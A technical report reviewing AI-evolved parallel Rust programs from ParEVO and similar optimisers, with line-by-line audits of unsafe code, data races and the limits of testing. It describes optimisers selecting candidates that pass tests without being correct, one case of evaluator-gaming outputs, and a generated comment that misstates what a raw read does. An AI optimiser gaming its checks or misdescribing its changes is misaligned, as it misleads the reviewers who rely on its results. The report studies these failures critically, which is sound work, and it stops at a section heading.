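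Safe Rust can avoid extra runtime checks when the program's structure fixes which elements each task writes. To square every number in an array, for example, a programmer can use Rayon, a Rust library for parallel loops, which hands each task a reference to one element. Rayon contains unsafe code, but its interface stops a task from reaching any other element. The compiler checks that the task uses the reference safely, without adding checks to the running program.

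The promise fails when the input determines where each task writes. Part of a sorting program might move each item to a position stored in a second array:

```rust
for i in 0..n {
    out[offsets[i]] = input[i];
}
```

If the sorting algorithm is correct, every offset is different, so all the iterations could run at once without conflict. But the compiler can't verify this from the code, so it rejects the obvious parallel version. Abdi, Posluns and colleagues (2024), in *When Is Parallelism Fearless and Zero-Cost with Rust?*, extended the suite to 14 programs and measured the alternatives on 24 threads.

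| How the tasks write | Slowdown compared with unsafe code | If two offsets are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Check that all offsets differ, then write | Up to 2.8 times | The check catches the error |
| `Relaxed` atomic stores | Close to none | Possibly a wrong answer, but defined behaviour |
| A lock on each element | 4 times in a histogram program | Possibly a wrong answer, but defined behaviour |
| A raw pointer in an unsafe block | None | Data race and undefined behaviour |

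Atomic stores are available only for small types such as integers, so the histogram program, which used larger structures, needed locks. Some checks take little time. If each task writes to a range of elements, and the ranges should follow one another in order, the program only has to confirm that the starting positions increase. Abdi and colleagues found the overhead of this check negligible and kept it even in their fast version.

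About 29% of the accesses to shared data in their parallel code were irregular, and every program had some. On average, replacing unsafe code with run-time checks and synchronisation made the programs take 1.3 times as long on one thread and 2.1 times as long on 24 threads. They used unsafe code for the high-overhead patterns in their main speed comparison with C++. Several of the human-written Rust programs that ParEVO competed against also used raw pointers before any AI optimiser worked on them.

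A person who chooses the raw pointer normally has a justification for it, such as a proof that the sorting step never produces the same offset twice, and a reviewer can ask to see it. The search can select the raw pointer without any justification, because a candidate whose offsets are distinct only on the test inputs scores the same as one whose offsets are always distinct.

Human arguments can be wrong too. One of the original C++ programs finds which characters occur in a text by having many tasks write 1 into a shared table, so two tasks that process the same character write to the same entry. Abdi and colleagues discovered this data race because the Rust compiler rejected their translation. `Relaxed` atomic stores fixed it.

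### The trade-off on graph problems

Yang and colleagues report a conflict between correctness and speed in their results. They fine-tuned a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by training it further on examples that taught it to use ParlayLib, a C++ library of parallel building blocks. They then compared the fine-tuned model with the original on graph problems. Each figure is the expected result of a single attempt, without evolutionary search.

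| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that compiled | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Share that passed the tests | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Average speedup over a sequential program | 21.76 | 13.67 |

Their explanation is that the fine-tuned model tends to use stable library functions instead of "risky, fine-grained atomic operations". In their conference slides, they call the lost speed an "alignment tax" and "a feature, not a bug", because the resulting programs are more predictable.

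Much of the rise in the pass rate after fine-tuning came from more programs compiling. Among programs that compiled, the pass rate rose from roughly 68% to 78%. The speed penalty was specific to graph problems, since the average speedup across all 59 benchmark problems rose from 85 to 107. These averages depend heavily on a few very fast solutions. Neither the pass rate nor the speedup accounts for data races that the tests missed, so the table doesn't show how much undefined behaviour fine-tuning removed.

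In Yang and colleagues' main example, a shortest-path problem, safety seems even less likely to explain the slowdown. The original model's program took about 0.08 milliseconds and the fine-tuned model's about 2.1. The fast program marks each vertex as visited with an atomic compare-and-exchange, which writes a new value only if the old one is still there. This is a legitimate way to synchronise threads. The slow program first copies the entire table of connections and later updates its queue on a single thread. Most of its extra time probably comes from those choices, which the language's rules did not require.

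Abdi and colleagues provide better evidence of how much safety slows code down, because they compared versions of the same algorithms with and without unsafe code. A search for speed would strongly favour raw pointers if they could avoid a slowdown of 2.1 times.

### High-level building blocks as a remedy

Yang and colleagues argue that a model should combine library functions that already run in parallel, rather than manage threads and shared memory itself. Basic ones include map, which applies a function to every element, filter, which keeps the elements that meet a condition, and scan, which computes running totals. The library handles the scheduling, so the model only has to choose the right function for each loop. With a system such as OpenMP, in which annotations tell a C++ compiler to run a loop in parallel, the model must also keep track of which variables the threads share, and they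 expect this to cause more races.

One of their training examples shows how such functions can replace a lock. The program has to collect events from many rows of a grid into one list. Tasks that appended to the list directly would need to synchronise, so each task first counts the events in its row. A scan over the counts gives every row its starting position in the list. Each task then goes through its row again and writes its events from that position onwards, so no two tasks write to the same element.

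This works only if the second pass produces as many events as the first pass counted. If someone later changes the condition in only one pass, a task can write into its neighbour's part of the list, and the C++ compiler will not report the error. Building blocks remove the races from scheduling and combining results, but a function passed to them can still write to shared memory. ParEVO's evolved Rust programs also rely on such functions, and several of them pass raw pointers into the parallel code.

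The test results only partly support the argument. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small model on equal amounts of text, one on ParlayLib and the other on OpenMP, and tested them on three problems. The OpenMP model passed 55% of the time on a Fourier transform, compared with 2% for the ParlayLib model, and 10% of the time on shortest paths, compared with 8%. On finding a graph's largest component, the ParlayLib model passed 6% of the time and the OpenMP model never passed. The ParlayLib programs that passed had larger speedups on all three problems.

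The model's familiarity with the library probably matters as well. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Pro passed 72% of the time with OpenMP and 23% with ParlayLib, and most of its ParlayLib programs did not compile. In Rust with Rayon, which offers building blocks similar to ParlayLib's, it passed 82% of the time.

Tasks that only read shared data and return their results have no writes that could race. This is a better argument that building blocks prevent hidden races than pass rates, because we can't settle the question from pass rates. The compiler prevents racing writes in safe Rust, but in C++ a reviewer has to check every function the program passes to the library.

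### Correctness checks in other optimisers

Other optimisers use the same basic loop, and they differ more in what they check than in how they search. AlphaEvolve's users typically supply the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The evaluator therefore checks for races only if the user included that check. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's candidates sometimes raise their score without solving the problem, for example by returning an unexpected type of value that the evaluator mishandles. Omitting a synchronisation step can similarly raise the score without doing what the user intended, but it is harder to notice because the outputs look right.

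OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve's method, and ParEVO builds on it. In its basic form, it doesn't necessarily discard programs that fail. *CodeEvolve* (Borra, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that extends OpenEvolve to Java and to Apex, the company's own programming language. In 20 rounds on Apex code, unmodified OpenEvolve produced on average about 8 programs that passed all the unit tests. A filter that kept only passing programs raised the population's average quality score from 0.65 to 0.85. The full system, which also repairs failing candidates, produced 19.5 passing programs out of 20.

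For Java, CodeEvolve builds each candidate, runs unit and performance tests, applies static checks to the source code, and asks a language model for a review. This review is the kind of judgement that ParEVO rejects, but its scores carry a weight of only 0.1. Borra and colleagues describe no check for data races. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an unrelated open-source system of the same name that also selects programs using execution feedback and fitness scores.

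*Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies OpenEvolve to GPU kernels, the small programs that run across thousands of threads on a graphics processor. Its score combines compilation, correctness and speedup. The model also receives running times, hardware details and error logs, but the listed feedback includes no race detector report. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) presents ACCLAIM, a system whose testing agent can write extra test inputs on demand. The paper describes testing as the usual approach for both CPU and GPU optimisers, acknowledges that tests can miss bugs, and suggests that a verification agent could replace the testing agent in future.

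| System | What it checks | Race or aliasing check in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| ParEVO | Compilation, tests, same output in five runs | None reported, apart from the Rust compiler's checks on safe code |
| AlphaEvolve | Whatever the user's evaluator tests | Only if the user adds one |
| Kernel-Smith, using OpenEvolve | Compilation and correctness of results | None reported |
| CodeEvolve (Salesforce) | Build, unit tests, static checks, language-model review | None reported |
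| ACCLAIM | Tests, including newly written ones | None reported |

An evaluator can include a penalty for hidden faults. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, built a tool that searches for valid inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written original. It found 49 weaknesses in 30 programs from OpenEvolve and two similar systems. In 25 cases the evolved program was much slower on the new input, and in 7 it crashed or returned an invalid result where the original had worked. Instructions in the prompt did not prevent such weaknesses. When they ran the tool inside the search loop and lowered the score of any candidate it caught, the final programs avoided these weaknesses, but the gains in benchmark score shrank, and in some cases the best remaining program was close to the human original.

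The tool compares results and resource use, so it would miss a race that leaves the output valid. A race detector or an aliasing checker run at the same point could lower the score when it found faults. Some of the speedup would probably disappear, since part of it may have come from leaving out synchronisation the program needed.

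## Reviewing four published rewrites line by line

Yang and colleagues print four of ParEVO's Rust rewrites beside the human-written programs they were meant to beat. All eight listings contain unsafe code, including the four by people. The originals come from the Rust Parallel Benchmarks suite (RPB), which Abdi and colleagues translated from C++. A review therefore has to separate the faults a rewrite inherited from those it added. The programs solve four graph problems:

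- **Maximal independent set:** choose vertices, no two of them joined by an edge, until no more can be added.
- **Maximal matching:** choose edges, no two of them sharing a vertex, until no more can be added.
- **Spanning forest:** choose edges that connect everything the graph connects, without forming a cycle.
- **Minimum spanning forest:** do the same with the smallest total edge weight.

The verdicts below are inferences from the printed code and the language's rules, except those credited to Yang and colleagues. A few verdicts depend on helper code that the listings omit.

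### The reserve-and-commit loop

All four programs run inside a loop called `spec_for`, short for "speculative for". Whether their memory accesses race depends on how this loop orders its work. Blelloch, Fineman and colleagues, in *Internally Deterministic Parallel Algorithms Can Be Fast* (2012), describe the design, which they call deterministic reservations. It starts from a sequential algorithm that handles items one at a time in a fixed order. The programmer splits the work on each item into a reserve function and a commit function, and the loop then proceeds in rounds:

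1. The loop takes a batch of items from the front of the queue.
2. It runs the reserve function on the whole batch in parallel. Each item reads the shared data and, where it might conflict with another item, puts its number in a reservation slot. If several items want the same slot, the earliest one gets it.
3. It runs the commit function on the whole batch in parallel. Items that hold the slots they need make their changes, and the others fail.
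4. Failed items return to the front of the queue for the next round.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate parallel loops, and each ends only when all its tasks have finished. So every reserve in a round happens before every commit in that round, and every commit happens before the reserves of the next round.

The independent-set program shows the effect. It keeps one byte per vertex, which is 0 while the vertex is undecided, 1 if the program has chosen it and 2 if the program has excluded it. A vertex looks only at its lower-numbered neighbours. If one of them is in the set, the vertex is out. If none is in the set but one is still undecided, the vertex waits. Take three vertices in a line, with edges 0–1 and 1–2:

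| Round | What the reserve phase reads | What the commit phase decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertex 0 has no earlier neighbour. Vertex 1 sees that 0 is undecided, and vertex 2 sees that 1 is undecided | Vertex 0 is in |
| 2 | Vertex 1 sees that 0 is in. Vertex 2 sees that 1 is undecided | Vertex 1 is out |
| 3 | Vertex 2 sees that 1 is out | Vertex 2 is in |

The program reads other vertices' bytes only in the reserve phase and writes bytes only in the commit phase. With a join between the phases, a read in one cannot race with a write in the other, so a reviewer only needs to look for races between tasks in the same phase.

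This is the published C++ design. RPB is a port of those C++ programs, and its loop takes the same pair of functions, so it very probably joins its threads at the same points. The verdicts on races are based on that assumption, so anyone deciding whether to accept the code should confirm it in the source of `spec_for`. If the two phases could overlap, several of the programs would have additional races.

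### Maximal independent set: a mislabelled race

In the human-written program, the reserve function reads a neighbour's byte by ordinary indexing, and the commit function writes the vertex's own byte through a raw pointer. In simplified form:

```rust
let flags_ptr = flags.as_ptr() as usize;

// reserve, for vertex i
let f = flags[ngh];

// commit, for vertex i
unsafe { (flags_ptr as *mut u8).add(i).write(new_flag) };
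```

The human-written program probably has no data race, although Yang and colleagues label the read a data race and undefined behaviour. The read would be a race if one thread could be reserving while another was committing. But if the threads join between the phases, all the reads finish before the first write begins. Within the commit phase, each vertex writes a different byte, so the writes don't race with each other.

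It does break another rule by writing through a pointer obtained from `Vec::as_ptr`. The standard library's documentation forbids writing through that pointer, or any pointer derived from it, unless the data is inside an `UnsafeCell`. Casting the pointer to an integer and back does not lift the restriction.

The code breaks a documented contract, but the practical risk is smaller than that suggests. A Rust vector is a small header that stores the address of a separate block of memory, where the elements are. Calling `as_ptr` takes a shared reference to the header only, and returns the pointer that the vector already uses to write its own elements. In the earlier `bump` example, the shared reference covered the elements. Neither Stacked Borrows nor Tree Borrows gives a clear reason to reject the vector version, and a tool that tracks provenance would probably report nothing. A reviewer should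 still ask for `as_mut_ptr` instead, because a future library release could rely on the contract.

ParEVO's rewrite stores the flags as atomic bytes (`AtomicU8`) and reads and writes them with `Relaxed` ordering. Threads may write to an atomic through a shared reference, so the rewrite no longer uses the questionable raw pointer. If the phases are joined, the program didn't need atomics to avoid a race, but they make it safe even if the phases overlap. `Relaxed` would then be enough, because a flag does not signal that any other data is ready, and a vertex that reads an outdated 0 waits for another round.

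The optimiser had help in finding this version, because the prompt that Yang and colleagues print for this problem already imports `AtomicU8` and `Relaxed` under a build option named `AW_safe`. RPB has switches that turn its unsafe parallel features on and off, and "AW" is Abdi and colleagues' abbreviation for tasks that read and write arbitrary locations. The import therefore probably came from RPB's own safe version of the program.

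The rewrite still contains three kinds of unsafe operation. When it reads a neighbour's flag, it skips the bounds check:

```rust
if ngh < i {
    let f = unsafe { flags_slice.get_unchecked(ngh).load(Relaxed) };
    // ...
}
```

The unchecked read is safe because the line before it ensures that `ngh` is below `i`. The loop runs over vertices 0 to n − 1 and the array has n flags, so `ngh` is in range even if the graph contains invalid data. The commit function also skips a bounds check, but its index is `i`, which is in range too. Both accesses rely on `spec_for` passing only numbers from the range it was given.

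At the end, the rewrite turns the vector of atomic bytes into a vector of plain bytes without copying it. It wraps the old vector in `ManuallyDrop`, which stops Rust from freeing the memory, and builds a new vector from the same address, length and capacity. This could go wrong in several ways, so it needs checking against the documentation:

- An `AtomicU8` has the same size and alignment as a `u8`, and every value of one is valid for the other.
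- Only the new vector will free the memory, so there is no double free.
- The pointer comes from `as_mut_ptr`, so the new vector may write through it.
- No thread can still be using the atomics. The threads have joined, and the compiler would refuse to move the old vector while a reference to it was in use.

The conversion is sound, and so is the rest of the printed function. The other three rewrites each have at least one fault in the code that Yang and colleagues show.

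### Maximal matching: the "fresh memory access"

The matching program processes edges. For each vertex, it keeps a reservation slot and a boolean that records whether a chosen edge already uses that vertex. An edge reserves both its endpoints if both are free. If the edge still holds both reservations in the commit phase, it marks both vertices as matched.

The human-written version again reads by ordinary indexing and writes through a pointer from `as_ptr`. ParEVO's version uses a raw pointer for the reads as well:

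```rust
// Human-written
if matched[u] || matched[v] || u == v { return false; }

// ParEVO
if u == v { return false; }
let mp = matched_ptr as *const bool;
if unsafe { *mp.add(u) || *mp.add(v) } { return false; }
```

According to a comment in the new code, the raw read "forces fresh memory access". In their caption, Yang and colleagues also say that consistent raw pointer access ensures "memory visibility" and that the original's mix of access styles could cause aliasing bugs.

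A raw read is an ordinary memory access, so the compiler may replace it with a value it read earlier, as in the example of the thread that waits for a plain flag. Rust also has a volatile read, which the compiler must carry out as written, but it does not synchronise threads and can still take part in a data race.

The comment is wrong whether or not the threads join between the phases. If they do, the join makes every earlier write visible, so `matched[u]` returns the current value just as reliably as the raw read. If they don't, both versions have a data race.

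The claim about aliasing is also weak. Indexing a vector creates a shared reference to its elements, and writing through another pointer while that reference is in use would be a problem. But here each reference lasts only as long as the read, and the writes come after the join, so no such reference is in use when a thread writes. The next round creates new references.

The commit phase is free of races for a different reason. Each slot holds one edge's number, and an edge marks its endpoints only if both of their slots hold its number. Two edges that share a vertex cannot both mark their endpoints in the same round, so no two threads write to the same boolean.

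The raw read removes a bounds check, which the caption doesn't mention. In the original, `matched[u]` checked that `u` was in range, which also protected the later unsafe writes. An edge with an out-of-range endpoint would stop the program with an error in the reserve phase, before the commit phase could write outside the array. In the rewrite, the program reads outside the array first. The ordinary indexing into the reservation slots that follows may still stop the program, but only after the undefined behaviour has happened.

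`maximal_matching` is a safe function, so it must be sound for every edge list that safe code can pass to it. It sizes its array from two fields of the edge list, `num_rows` and `num_cols`, which the benchmark code reads directly. In Rust, code that can read a field can also change it in a value it owns, so safe code can build an edge list whose stated size is too small for its edges. The old function would panic on that input, while the new one has undefined behaviour, so the rewrite is unsound in a way that the original was not.

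Neither version has a clear case of undefined behaviour for a well-formed graph, but both break the `as_ptr` contract. The rewrite adds a fault without fixing any in the original, although the change is described as a correction in its comments.

### Minimum spanning forest: many exclusive references

Both spanning-forest programs must check whether two vertices are already connected. They use a union-find structure, in which each vertex stores a parent and each group of connected vertices forms a tree. The `find` function follows parents up to the root. Two vertices with the same root are connected, so adding an edge between them would form a cycle. The `link` function joins two trees by making one root the parent of the other.

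In the minimum spanning forest program, every reserve call looks up both ends of an edge. The human-written code does this in a way that ParEVO's rewrite keeps:

```rust
let uf_ptr = &uf as *const UnionFind as usize;

// In the reserve function, on many threads at once
let luf = unsafe { (uf_ptr as *mut UnionFind).as_mut().unwrap() };
let root = luf.find(vertex);
```

The call to `as_mut` creates an exclusive reference to the whole structure. Several threads make this call during the reserve phase, which breaks the aliasing rule even if none of them writes anything. Joining the threads between phases doesn't prevent this. The pointer also came from `&uf`, a shared reference that gives no permission to write to the structure.

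Whether a tool reports the problem depends on its aliasing model. Stacked Borrows treats the creation of an exclusive reference as a write, so a checker using it should report an error the first time a thread calls `as_mut`. Tree Borrows treats it as a read, so a checker using that model reports an error only at an actual write. `UnionFind` probably keeps its parents in a vector. If so, `find` would write to the vector's separate memory and not to the structure itself, and the overlapping references might be allowed under Tree Borrows.

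In Blelloch and colleagues' design, `find` may write as well as read. After finding the root, it can point the vertices it passed directly at the root, which makes later searches shorter. This is called path compression. Suppose vertex 4 has parent 3, 3 has parent 2, and 2 has parent 1, the root. Thread A calls `find(4)` and changes the parent of 3 from 2 to 1. At the same moment, thread B calls `find(3)` and reads that parent. B ends at vertex 1 whether it reads 2 or 1.

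Blelloch and colleagues conclude that simultaneous finds need no compare-and-swap or other special memory operation, since each parent can change to only one value, the root. They also keep finds and links in separate phases, so the root cannot change during a search. This is a good argument that the algorithm gives the right answer, but it relies on each read and write being indivisible, which Rust guarantees only for atomic operations. If A's write and B's read are ordinary accesses, they are a data race.

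The human-written Rust program breaks the rule on exclusive references, and very likely has this data race too. It makes an exclusive reference to call `find`, which suggests that the function requires one, as a function that rewrites parents without atomics would. A race detector should be able to report the conflict if the tested run includes a suitable pair of searches.

ParEVO's rewrite leaves both faults in place and mainly removes checks. Yang and colleagues call this a "Maximal Unsafe" strategy, which they say relies on edge indices always being valid and trades safety checks for speed. Some of the removed checks protected much more than others.

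| Change in the rewrite | What it relies on | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| `unwrap_unchecked` replaces `unwrap` after `as_mut` | The pointer is not null | Safe: the address comes from a live variable or vector |
| A raw pointer replaces indexing into the reservation slots | `find` returns a number below n | Safe if `find` checks its own index |
| The new pointer to the slots comes from `as_ptr` | Nothing writes to ordinary memory through it | Safe if the slots are atomic, as in the C++ design |

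The null checks were never useful, since a pointer to the wrong memory would have passed them. The bounds check may not have been useful either, but a reviewer has to read `UnionFind` to find out. If `find` uses ordinary vector indexing, an out-of-range endpoint stops the program there, and every root it returns is a valid slot number. If `find` uses unchecked access, the removed check was the last protection against writing outside the slots.

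The rewrite also puts the whole body of the reserve function in one unsafe block. The original used two short ones, which showed the reader exactly where it followed raw pointers. The change doesn't affect the compiled program, but it makes the next review harder.

Like the original, the rewrite stores the two roots in the edge record through a pointer obtained with `as_ptr`. Each task writes only to its own edge, so there is no race, but writing through that pointer breaks the same contract as before. Yang and colleagues omit the commit function from the listing, so readers can't tell from the printed code whether that function is sound. The faults in the reserve function alone are enough to reject the rewrite, and would be enough to reject the human-written program too.

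### Spanning forest: atomics and a hidden change of interface

The human-written spanning forest program has the same two faults. It creates overlapping exclusive references to its union-find structure in the reserve phase, and its parallel searches probably race. It also creates overlapping references in the commit phase, when several threads call `link` at once. Those calls write to different parents, because each must hold the reservation on the root it changes.

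Here ParEVO removed the faults. The rewrite replaces `UnionFind` with a new type, `AtomicUnionFind`, and the threads call `find` and `link` on it through ordinary shared references, with no raw pointer. This lets the compiler check that the type is safe to share. If the type contains no unsafe code, it cannot have a data race. Yang and colleagues don't print the code for `AtomicUnionFind`, which is the main thing left for a reviewer to read. A search for the keyword `unsafe` would be a good start.

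If the type uses unsafe code, the reviewer should check that `find` reads and compresses paths with atomic operations. `Relaxed` ordering would be enough, provided the phases are joined, because a search needs only the parent numbers.

The rewrite skips three bounds checks, two in the reserve function and one in the commit function. In simplified form:

```rust
// reserve
let e = unsafe { es.get_unchecked(i) };
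// ...
unsafe { rs.get_unchecked(s.v as usize).reserve(i as DefInt) };

// commit
let slot = unsafe { rs.get_unchecked(s.v as usize) };
if slot.check(i as DefInt) {
    // link the two trees
}
```

The two accesses to `rs`, the reservation slots, depend on `find` in the same way as in the minimum spanning forest program. The access to `es`, the edges, needs `i` to be less than the number of edges. The original program loops up to `ea.non_zeros`, a field that records how many edges there should be, and reads each edge with a bounds check. If the rewrite uses the same limit, it will read past the end of `es` whenever `non_zeros` is too large. Looping up to the actual length of the edge vector, as the minimum spanning forest program does, would keep the access in range and make the missing check harmless.

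ParEVO also changed how the function is called. The original takes an edge list, and the new version takes an extra argument, `rs_cache`, which keeps the reservation slots so that the next call can reuse their memory. This is safe code, and it looks correct. If the stored vector has the right length, the function resets every slot before using it, and otherwise it allocates a new vector. But existing callers would have to change, and only a program that calls the function repeatedly on graphs with the same number of vertices would avoid allocating new slots.

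This rewrite improves on the original for well-formed graphs, pending a review of `AtomicUnionFind`. It is probably unsound as a safe function until the edge access has a check or the loop has a better limit.

### What the speedups paid for

Yang and colleagues measured the programs on 32 threads and reported the best speedup across their test inputs.

| Program | Speedup | Human-written original | ParEVO's rewrite |
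|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal independent set | 4.13 times | Breaks the `as_ptr` contract | No fault in the printed code |
| Maximal matching | 1.07 times | Breaks the `as_ptr` contract | Still breaks it, and now reads out of bounds on malformed input |
| Minimum spanning forest | 1.10 times | Overlapping exclusive references, probable data race | Same faults, fewer checks |
| Spanning forest | 1.31 times | Overlapping exclusive references, probable data race | Faults gone if `AtomicUnionFind` is sound, but an unchecked edge access |

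The two rewrites that adopted atomics gained the most, and the two that extended the use of raw pointers gained 7% and 10%. Each rewrite changed several things at once, and Yang and colleagues give no timings that separate them, so the larger gains may not have come from the atomics.

In the independent-set program, ParEVO raised the loop's block size from 20 to 256 and dropped two other loop settings. Its version also no longer writes a flag for vertices that are still undecided. In the matching program, ParEVO raised the block size from 10 to 16 and changed the code that collects the result to make one pass over the slots instead of two. The minimum spanning forest rewrite creates its reservation slots in parallel instead of one by one. Any of these changes could account for a gain of a few per cent without unsafe operations.

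The block size could matter a great deal. Blelloch and colleagues explain that a round with too few items leaves processors idle, while in a round with too many, more items fail and have to be retried. The best size depends on the algorithm and probably the graph, so one tuned on the benchmark's inputs may not suit other inputs.

Yang and colleagues also report each program's speedup on 32 threads over one thread. If each speedup compares a program with its own one-thread run on the same input, multiplying the speedup by the 32-thread time estimates the one-thread time.

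| Program | Original, 32 threads / 1 thread | Rewrite, 32 threads / 1 thread | Rewrite's speedup on 1 thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal independent set | 0.319 s / 0.36 s | 0.077 s / 0.072 s | 4.9 times |
| Maximal matching | 0.206 s / 4.5 s | 0.193 s / 4.1 s | 1.09 times |
| Minimum spanning forest | 0.420 s / 5.6 s | 0.380 s / 5.3 s | 1.07 times |
| Spanning forest | 0.116 s / 1.2 s | 0.089 s / 1.4 s | 0.87 times |

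Yang and colleagues attribute the independent-set result to "a superior parallel strategy", but the rewrite was slightly slower on 32 threads than on one. Its advantage over the original was also larger on a single thread, where synchronisation between threads plays no part. The gain most likely comes from lower overhead in the loop, probably because of the change in block size. Someone who needed this result on this input could run the program on one thread.

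The spanning forest rewrite shows the opposite pattern, running about 14% slower than the original on one thread and 31% faster on 32. The atomic union-find may slow each access, while other changes may more than make up for this when many threads are running. Reusing the slots could be one of those changes, since clearing memory the program already holds may scale better than allocating new memory.

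The code for matching and minimum spanning forest could have been made faster without these faults. Abdi and colleagues found `Relaxed` atomics almost as fast as unsafe code in a comparison that included all four human-written programs. A reviewer could therefore keep the larger blocks, the single collection pass and the parallel allocation from ParEVO's versions, and reject the raw pointers.

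## Why the tests pass

All four of ParEVO's rewrites passed their tests, including the three with faults in the printed code. A faulty parallel program can pass for several unrelated reasons. Rerunning the tests helps only if the schedule that causes the failure seldom occurs. If the compiler, the processor, the output check or the choice of inputs hides the fault, every run will pass.

### Rare schedules

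If a program gives a wrong answer in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 95% chance of passing five in a row (0.99⁵). A program that fails 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, five clean runs therefore exclude only failure rates above about 45%.

| Clean runs | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
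| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The runs are not fully independent, because the same machine under the same load tends to produce similar schedules. A reviewer may therefore learn less from five runs than the table suggests.

An AI optimiser tests many candidates, which raises the chance that one with a race will pass. Suppose ten candidates each contain a race that causes 30% of runs to fail. Each has a 17% chance of passing five runs, so the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 84%. If leaving out the synchronisation also made that candidate the fastest, the search returns it.

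Well-maintained test suites miss bugs that appear only under certain thread schedules too. In *Fray*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran 2,664 existing tests from three mature Java projects (Apache Kafka, Apache Lucene and Google Guava) with a tool that controls which thread runs next. They found 18 bugs that could make 371 of the tests (about 14%) fail under particular schedules. Developers already knew about some of these bugs but had been unable to reproduce them. According to Li and colleagues, the usual practice is still to rerun concurrent tests and see whether anything fails.

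### A scheduler with a guarantee

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes probabilistic concurrency testing, which chooses threads at random instead of leaving the choice to the operating system, and has a known minimum chance of finding a bug. That minimum depends on the bug's depth, the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantee the failure. For example, a bug that causes a failure whenever one thread uses an object before another thread has created it has a depth of 1.

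For a program with n threads, k steps and a bug of depth d, the scheduler works as follows:

1. It gives the threads random priorities.
2. It picks d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
3. It always runs the highest-priority thread that is not waiting for something. At a change point, it moves the running thread below all the starting priorities.

Each run then finds the bug with a probability of at least

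```text
1 / (n · k^(d−1))
```

The lost update from the start of the report has depth 2, because each thread must read the counter before the other writes it. Two threads each take three steps (read, compute, write), so n is 2 and k is 6. The guaranteed chance is 1/(2 × 6), or 1 in 12.

The real chance is higher. Suppose thread A starts with the higher priority. If the change point falls on A's second or third step, A stops after reading 0. Thread B then runs from start to finish and writes 1, and A resumes and also writes 1. The update is lost at two of the six change points, and the same holds if B starts first, so the chance is 1 in 3. The formula gives a minimum for the worst possible program, but in many programs the same bug can occur in several ways.

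For bugs deeper than 1, the minimum shrinks quickly as programs grow. With 32 threads, ten million steps and a bug of depth 2, it is 1 in 320 million. Burckhardt and colleagues reduce k by counting only the operations through which threads communicate, but the minimum is still higher for smaller tests.

The guarantee applies only to this scheduler. An ordinary operating system doesn't choose threads this way and may almost never produce the failing schedule. Burckhardt and colleagues ran six programs with known bugs a million times each under heavy load, with the setup tuned to make failures more likely. They then ran each program a million times under their scheduler. The last column below is calculated from the failure rate under heavy load, assuming independent runs.

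| Program | Bug depth | Failure rate under heavy load | Failure rate under the random scheduler | Chance that five heavy-load runs all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT (numerical benchmark) | 1 | 6% | 50% | 73% |
| LU (numerical benchmark) | 1 | 7% | 50% | 70% |
| Barnes (numerical benchmark) | 1 | 0.74% | 49% | 96% |
| Pbzip2 (file compression) | 2 | 0 | 70% | About 100% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.2% | About 100% |
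| Dryad (data processing) | 2 | 0 | 16% | About 100% |

Five runs would probably have missed every one of these bugs, and a million runs missed half of them.

Adding randomness does not always solve the problem. Suppose a failure occurs only if one thread completes 22 steps before the other takes its first. A scheduler that tosses a coin to choose the thread at every step produces that order about once in four million runs, because it must choose the same thread 22 times in a row. A scheduler that assigns random priorities produces it half the time, because it lets one thread run far ahead of the other.

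### How few threads and accesses a bug needs

The random scheduler works well on real programs because most of their concurrency bugs have simple triggers. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. In 101 of them (96%), the failure needed no more than two threads. For 92% of the bugs, enforcing a particular order among at most four memory accesses or lock operations was enough to trigger the failure reliably.

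One of the MySQL bugs needed only three accesses. A thread checked that a pointer was not null and then used it, and the program crashed if another thread set the pointer to null in between.

*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 200 kernel bugs, 98.5% of which needed at most two threads. Both studies used bugs that developers had already diagnosed and fixed. Failures that need many threads are harder to diagnose, so they may be more common than in these samples.

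These bugs involve little code, but they are hard to find because the second thread has to act in a gap that may be only a few instructions wide. A rewrite that runs on 32 threads can probably fail with fewer, so a test with two threads and a controlled schedule can expose a bug that a huge test with an uncontrolled schedule misses.

### Faults that depend on the compiler

A test checks one compiled version of a program. If the source has undefined behaviour but the compiler happened to produce the instructions the programmer had in mind, that version may never fail under any schedule. Consider a thread that waits for an ordinary flag and calls a function each time round the loop:

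```rust
while unsafe { !DONE } {
    pause();
}
```

Suppose `pause` comes from another library and the compiler can't see its code. The compiler must then assume that `pause` might change `DONE`, so the program rereads the flag on every pass and the loop ends when it should. A later build may inline `pause`, which means copying its body into the loop. If that body doesn't touch `DONE`, the compiler can make the program read the flag only once, before the loop, and the program may hang. The loop's source code is the same in both builds, and the data race is present in both.

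The same effect can result from a new compiler version, a different optimisation level or target processor, or an unrelated edit that makes a function short enough to inline. By default, Rust's build tool, Cargo, tests an unoptimised build, where such faults are least likely to appear. The `write_both` function from earlier may return 2 in that build and 1 in the optimised one that users receive.

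Reviewers should at least test the optimised build. Trying several compiler versions and optimisation levels gives the fault more chances to appear, but it cannot cover future compilers. Checking whether the source follows the language's rules is more reliable.

Comments in two of the human-written programs printed in the ParEVO paper warn that the compiler may optimise a read "incorrectly". The review of the listings found that those reads are probably free of races, but five runs of one build could not rule out the kind of fault that the comments describe. The human-written spanning-forest programs break the aliasing rules and probably also contain data races, yet the paper reports running times for them and mentions no failures.

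### Faults that the test machine cannot produce

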